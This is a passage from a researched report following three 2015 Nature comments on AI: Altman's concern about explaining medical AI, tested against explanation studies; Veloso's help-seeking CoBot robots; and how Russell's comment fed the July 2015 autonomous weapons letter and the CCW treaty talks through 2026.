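His other concern was that clinicians would be unable to understand or explain what the best systems told them. He thought most would reject a complex recommendation without a clear account of how and why the system had reached it. He considered Bayesian assessments easy to present and deep networks much less so. A simple Bayesian assessment starts from how common a disease is and adjusts the odds for each finding. Suppose that 10% of patients with some complaint have the disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a symptom is six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A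 test result with a ratio of three then raises them to 18 to 9, or 67%, provided the two findings are independent given whether the patient has the disease. A doctor can see how much each finding contributed and can dispute any of the numbers. A deep network combines its inputs through millions of weights, and few of these correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. (Bayesian models with hundreds of interdependent variables are hard to present too.)

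Clinicians say they want explanations, but they turn out to be easier to persuade than Altman expected. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Of these, 88% thought it important that AI explain a diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

A larger trial from 2023 had similar results. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and half of them saw an explanation along with the AI's assessment, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3.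 With explanations, the biased AI still lowered it by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

The most favourable summary is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 51 studies. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 found an improvement, but some of these compared AI plus explanations with no AI at all. In one study that the reviewers counted as positive, AI alone raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, and two found that they did. The reviewers rated about 60% of all the studies as at high risk of bias, often because very few clinicians had taken part.

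Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, but it is unclear whether this solves Altman's problem. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this gain may have come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers kept only cases where all versions were equally right or wrong, the explanations no longer had a significant effect, though this also removed many of the cases where AI could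 have made a difference.

Citations are another way to let a doctor check the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if the sources did not seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random. Still, persuasive sources may do the most harm when the doctor should reject the AI's answer.

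Altman was right that explanation would be a problem, but he expected clinicians to refuse advice they could not understand. The greater danger now seems to be that they accept bad advice that comes with a plausible explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* concludes that verifying a system's outputs is more reliable than having it explain them. But *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* points out that clinicians in poorer countries often lack the further tests or specialists that could confirm a diagnosis, and so depend more on the explanation. Altman's two concerns are therefore connected, since the places with the least access to good care also have the fewest means of catching an AI's mistakes.

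### Veloso: robots that ask for help

In "Embrace a robot–human world", Manuela Veloso wrote that robots "may always" have limits in perception, understanding and movement, and that they would complement people rather than replace them. Her evidence came from the CoBots, four robots that had shared a Carnegie Mellon building with her group for three years. They looked a bit like lecterns on wheels and had depth sensors, a screen and a basket. They could escort visitors or carry things between offices, but they had no arms, so people had to open doors, press lift buttons and put things in the basket for them. They also failed to recognise many objects and often needed clarification of what people said to them.

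Veloso's answer was symbiotic autonomy, in which a robot acts alone where it can and asks people or the internet for help where it cannot. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes how this works. The robot estimates its chance of completing an action and asks for help if the chance is below a threshold. It has no chance of opening a door, so it always asks for help with that. When it is moving around, whether it asks depends on how uncertain its position is. The software keeps many guesses about where the robot is and measures how far apart they are. It also checks whether they imply different next moves, such as turning or going straight on.

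The researchers tested this on an 818-metre route through twelve meetings. Without help, CoBot took 1,692 seconds. In another run, it asked a person to mark its position on a map whenever either measure showed uncertainty. It asked 62 questions and took 2,015 seconds, because it waited so long for answers. When it asked only if both measures showed uncertainty, it asked eight questions and took 1,653 seconds, 39 seconds (about 2%) less than without help. Five visitors then followed CoBot to four meetings each. Four would use it again, but four also thought it asked too many questions.

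Help was more valuable at the lifts, which a CoBot could not use alone. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017), a workshop talk with her group's papers attached, includes the main results. A CoBot first asked anyone waiting at the lift, since helping took them almost no effort. If nobody came, it chose an office to visit based on the distance, how busy the person was likely to be and how recently it had asked them. This saved about four minutes per task on average compared with waiting at the lift. In a two-week trial, one robot worked two hours every weekday on four floors and completed 140 tasks, 66 of which involved a lift. Even people who had never booked the robot helped it in and out.

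The CoBots had driven more than 1,000 km by 2015, but they still needed occasional help from an operator as well as from passers-by. With the group's best navigation method, they averaged 8.13 km between operator interventions, compared with 4.79 km for an older method. The newer software coped better with furniture that people kept moving, and in a large atrium the average distance rose from 0.62 to 4.42 km.

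These results come from a university building whose occupants probably liked robots, and over 100 of them had registered to use the service. Strangers in a hospital or supermarket might be less patient, and someone who presses a lift button for a robot carrying another person's parcel gets nothing in return. If many companies relied on such favours, people might stop doing them.

Veloso also wanted robots to make their inner state visible, for instance with lights that turn yellow when they are busy and green when they are free. Her group later wrote software that turns a robot's record of its route into sentences, in as much detail as the listener wants, so that the robot can tell an office worker why it was late. These explanations are more dependable than most in medicine because the software translates a record of what the robot did. Producing such explanations is harder when a deep network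 chooses the robot's movements, and by 2017 Veloso listed explanations for deep learning among her current work.

Robots have since overcome several of the CoBots' limits. Carnegie Mellon University's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* noted that the robots had no arms "at this time", but two-armed robots have now assembled gearboxes in competitions. Language models understand most spoken requests. Robots are still not reliable in general. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the latest study from AI100, Stanford's long-running project on the future of AI, lists AI in physical machines among the field's open grand challenges. Symbiotic autonomy, in which robots ask people for help, has also spread well beyond Veloso's building. Waymo's driverless taxis ask paid remote staff about situations they cannot interpret.

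Because Veloso says only "may always", no robot could prove her wrong, and the evidence so far supports her. But it doesn't follow that robots will complement people rather than replace them. Suppose that a delivery robot does the work of one person and needs human help for 5% of its working time. If the requests rarely overlap, one helper can look after nearly 20 robots, and the employer needs far fewer people. Whether the others find different work depends on the economy, not on the robots' limitations.

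## How the comment fed into the July 2015 letter and what followed

On 28 July 2015, two months after the comment, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, presented their open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires, and FLI hosted it online. The letter's opening echoed Russell's piece in *Nature*.

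### The two texts

The July letter is still online as the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Some of its sentences are nearly identical to Russell's, but others differ in important ways.

| Subject | Russell in *Nature*, May 2015 | The July letter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | feasible "within years, not decades" | the same words |
| Importance | "third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms" | the same words |
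| Example | armed quadcopters that hunt enemy combatants in a city | armed quadcopters that hunt "people meeting certain pre-defined criteria" |
| Not included | cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones | the same |
| Endpoint | "probable": millions of weapons, people defenceless | "obvious": "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" |
| Other sciences | physicists, chemists and biologists took positions | most chemists and biologists do not want to build such weapons, and scientists backed successful bans |
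| Request | societies should debate, study and vote | a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" |

The comment and the letter overlap because Russell was reusing his own words. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, named him as one of the letter's primary authors, and an NPR report carried by GBH (2015) called the letter his idea. He may have based both texts on his notes for the April meeting in Geneva, so the shared wording doesn't prove that the comment prompted the letter.

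The letter's quadcopter example is broader than the comment's. "Pre-defined criteria" could describe an enemy uniform or an ethnic group, and the letter lists ethnic cleansing, assassination and subduing populations among the likely uses of such weapons. The comment had already mentioned terrorists, and the letter added the black market, dictators and warlords.

The argument about the endpoint also changed, from one based on physics in Russell's *Nature* comment to one based on cost in the letter. The letter's drafters argued that autonomous weapons need no expensive or rare raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would then spread to everyone else. This is a better reason to expect large numbers of the weapons, but the lack of rare materials also makes a ban harder to enforce, because inspectors have no equivalent of enriched uranium to look for.

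The letter uses stronger precedents than Russell's comment did. It mentions physicists' support for the treaties against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers, both of which states have largely kept to, whereas Russell cited physicists' stand on nuclear weapons in general. The letter leaves out the laws of war, the DARPA programmes and the positions of individual states. It also asks for a ban directly, without mentioning the professional societies.

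The letter did not define "offensive", and Walsh told Communications of the ACM that "autonomous" had deliberately been left imprecise to give diplomats room to bargain. Russell had assured those diplomats in April that the definition of "autonomous" was straightforward. Without a definition of "offensive", the proposed ban might not have covered Russell's example on NPR, a sentry robot in the Korean Demilitarized Zone that can, in automatic mode, shoot a person without anyone's approval. A robot that guards a border is arguably a defensive weapon.

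Russell explained that a signatory could, without contradiction, work on AI weapons, for example to defend a country against an AI attack, while arguing for a treaty against them.

### The signatures

Published counts of the signatures range from about 1,000 to more than 34,000, mainly because FLI never closed the list. Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015), dated 27 July, gives over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 other people. Two days later, *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others. By 3 August, the number of researchers had passed 2,400, according to *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (Welsh, 2015). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' undated copy of the letter (2015) gives 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. Russell's 2022 essay gives 4,667 researchers and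 nearly 27,000 others, and FLI's page showed a total of 34,378 signatures in May 2026.

Most of the remaining differences arise because some reports count only researchers and others count everyone. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also filters out spam and duplicates and has staff review the names, according to its separate page for the list of signatories, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016). Researchers made up about 15% of the signatories in both the Campaign's count and Russell's.

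That minority included much of the field's leadership. Fourteen current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations signed, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. But not every signatory agreed with the whole text. The computer scientist Paulo Santos wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* that he had signed as a pacifist and would sign any letter against weapons. He preferred strict regulation to a ban, which he did not believe would stop anyone from developing autonomous weapons, since a robotics laboratory could build a crude version within weeks.

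### Critics and replies

Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist, argued in IEEE Spectrum that nobody could prevent autonomous weapons from existing, so engineers should make them ethical. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him at length. Ackerman thought a robot could follow rules of engagement by checking whether a person had a weapon, was aiming it or had fired it. He compared such robots to self-driving cars, which would be worth having if they were even 5% safer than human drivers. He asked whether we weren't obliged to develop armed robots if they might reduce casualties.

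George Dvorsky, who wrote the Gizmodo article and had signed the letter, replied that Ackerman had overlooked the words "beyond meaningful human control". This reply is weak because nobody had settled what those words meant. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh gave a better one in IEEE Spectrum. They argued that it is inconsistent to believe that trained soldiers follow the laws of war so badly that robots would do better, but that dictators and terrorists would follow them well enough to use robots only lawfully. Ackerman's ethical software would not protect anyone from an owner who removed it. But dictators and terrorists might also ignore a ban, so the reply works only if a treaty would keep them from getting mass-produced weapons.

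The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless". Walsh replied in The Conversation and summarised Galliott's case as four claims: robots cannot really kill without human intervention, armies already have such weapons, the real worry is sentient robots, and UN bans are virtually useless. Walsh cited the Korean sentry against the first claim. Galliott's example for the second was the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, which Walsh excluded as defensive. He added that a weapon's existence is no reason not to ban it, since states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines after banning them. To the last two claims, he replied that the letter's argument did not involve sentience and that treaties can stigmatise a weapon even if some states reject or break them.

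Walsh made the stronger case in these exchanges, but he overstated the support for a ban. He wrote that the ambassadors of Germany and Japan, the ICRC and, "for the time being", the US Department of Defense all backed one, but none of them had asked for a ban in Geneva that April.

Sean Welsh instead objected that the letter in effect asked researchers to withdraw from military robotics altogether, when they should engage with it. Russell's remark about signatories who work on AI weapons partly answers this objection, although few readers of the letter would have guessed that it allowed signatories to do such work.

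### What the professional societies did

Russell had asked for debates, ethics committees, position papers and votes. AAAI had already held a debate on autonomous weapons in January. Goose (2015) began his *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* there by thanking its members for choosing to highlight the subject.

At the Buenos Aires conference, Russell and Veloso both sat on a panel about who should speak for AI. *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) later collected written views from several panellists and other researchers. In it, Russell argued more carefully than he had in *Nature*. He acknowledged that a professional society might alienate members, stray beyond its expertise or intrude on government. He answered that a democratic procedure would deal with the first problem and common sense with the second, and, on the third,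 that any organisation may advocate a policy. He also cited closer precedents than before, namely the American Physical Society's position on nuclear testing and the American Medical Association's ban on members taking part in executions.

Barbara Grosz, a former AAAI president, disagreed, although she had signed the July letter. She thought it was irresponsible to attribute an opinion to a society when only some members held it, and asked how many dissenters it would take to make the claim false. She added that members might disagree about facts outside their expertise, such as how armies would use the weapons. She suggested that societies supply facts and that members who wanted political action work through advocacy groups. Kambhampati also wanted societies to host debates rather than take sides, and complained that autonomous weapons had dominated press coverage of the conference.

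AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich, took a similar approach. He said that AAAI should organise debates and workshops because its members disagreed about military AI, and he hoped that its new ethics committee would publish papers setting out the full range of opinion. Russell therefore got an ethics committee and the prospect of papers, but those papers would not state a position.

In December 2015, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) printed a debate between Goose and Arkin. The magazine's editor, Vardi, introduced it as a follow-up to the July letter in his editorial *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He doubted both that states would ban the weapons and that engineers would make them humane, since military designers mainly try to make weapons more lethal. As far as he knew, computing researchers had never before publicly grappled with such a weighty issue. Righetti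 et al. (2018) discussed the subject in IEEE's robotics magazine. ACM's American policy committee was still discussing the subject in April 2024, when it held the webinar announced in ACM's *Death by Algorithm* (2024).

None of the large American societies seems to have asked its members to vote on the question. The closest any society came to taking a position was in 2018, when the European Association for Artificial Intelligence and the Swedish AI Society signed a pledge organised by FLI. It is unclear whether their members voted on it first.

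### The film, the pledge and a second comment

Russell concluded that talks and letters were not enough, partly because journalists kept illustrating the subject with the Terminator. *Slaughterbots*, which he narrated and FLI paid for, premiered at the CCW meeting of November 2017. In the film, an arms company's chief executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of Congress and students. The film dramatises the millions of weapons described in the comment and the black market described in the letter. Russell recalls that many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real, and that stills from the film gradually replaced the Terminator in the press.

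FLI's pledge of July 2018 committed its signatories to more than the letter had. According to the text that DVHardware reproduces, they agreed that people must never let a machine decide whether someone dies, and promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was close to Russell's first idea, a code of conduct under which computer scientists would not design algorithms that can decide to kill people. He had proposed it in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked for his support.

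In February 2023 Russell wrote in *Nature* again, arguing in "AI weapons: Russia's war in Ukraine shows why the world must enact a ban" that the war was pushing armies towards autonomy. He now called for a ban in the title, though in 2015 he had at least formally left the choice to his readers.

### The talks in Geneva

In December 2016, CCW members replaced their informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which also had to decide by consensus. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. In 2023 the members told the group to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

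After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, as recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The non-binding text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, which states had been unable to do for years. It affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them and includes a requirement for human judgment and control, along with measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

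The American delegate praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment", a phrase that combines "control", the term most states preferred in 2015, with "judgment", the term the United States had preferred. The American, French and Italian descriptions of the text do not include the word "meaningful", which both Russell and the letter's drafters had used.

States disagreed about what to do with it:

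- Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Austria had a protocol in mind, and complained that a few delegations had weakened the text at the last minute.
- Switzerland also wanted binding rules but would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding ones. Panama wanted a protocol with prohibitions, and proposed no more than five days of meetings if the group was only going to repeat its discussions.
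- France was willing to negotiate but would settle for whatever mandate could win consensus.
- Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.
- The United States asked for a further mandate of several years, with more meetings and expert subgroups on how existing law applies. India also wanted more deliberation, and warned against stigmatising the technology.
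- Britain, China, Japan and South Korea welcomed the report and wanted the work to continue within the CCW. None of them called for a ban at that session.

In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat responsible for the subject, proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that seven countries had wanted a draft by 2027 and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October.

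The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. The 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an instrument over the next two years, in the words of the conference president, Julien Thöni (quoted in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Thöni said the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it regulates.

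The fullest account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty. He writes that most states had backed a binding protocol early in the week, and that Russia and the United States both gradually weakened the text. At about two in the morning it still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both, and they were gone by half past three. The meeting was closed, so Løvold relied on what delegates told him about Russia's part. The result, which Tegmark called "an empty agreement", is not in dispute. States will draw up the instrument by consensus, and they have not decided whether it will be binding.

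### How much goes back to the comment

The link from the comment to the letter is the best documented. The two texts share sentences and an author. FLI also knew about the comment, as Tegmark (2015) shows. His post, *AI Ethics in Nature*, recommended the four pieces to readers on 6 June, seven weeks before FLI hosted the letter. Elektor also connected the two, reminding readers that Russell had recently called on AI researchers to take a stance.

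Neither Russell nor the campaigners credit the comment with bringing the letter about. Russell traces the letter to the Geneva meeting, after which supporters of a treaty in the AI community realised that they "would need more than PowerPoint presentations". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015* (2015) lists Goose's appearance at AAAI, a talk in Davos and Roff's presentation in Puerto Rico as having "helped pave the way". A campaign is likely to emphasise its own events, but this one had been making most of the letter's arguments since 2013, and had approached Russell himself more than two years before he wrote for *Nature*.

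The letter also reached far more people. The Campaign counted more than 1,800 media articles about it, and the Financial Times came out in favour of a ban. Much of this attention was due to three signatories, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman (2015) found their names in almost all the coverage. She had also signed the letter, and thought the many prominent computer scientists on the list mattered more.

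Citation counts are a poor measure of Russell's share of the comment's influence. The University of Bristol's entry for the comment, *Robotics* (2015), showed 138 Scopus citations in June 2026, about 12 a year. The entry has Hauert's title but covers all four pages, so its count may include papers on medical AI that cite Altman as well as papers on weapons.

There is even less evidence that the comment influenced the UN talks. States had agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and had met twice by the time it appeared. Russell reached the delegates directly with his talk in April 2015 and his film in 2017. Governments were still arguing about human control in 2026, which is consistent with what he wrote in *Nature*, but that argument had begun before the comment.
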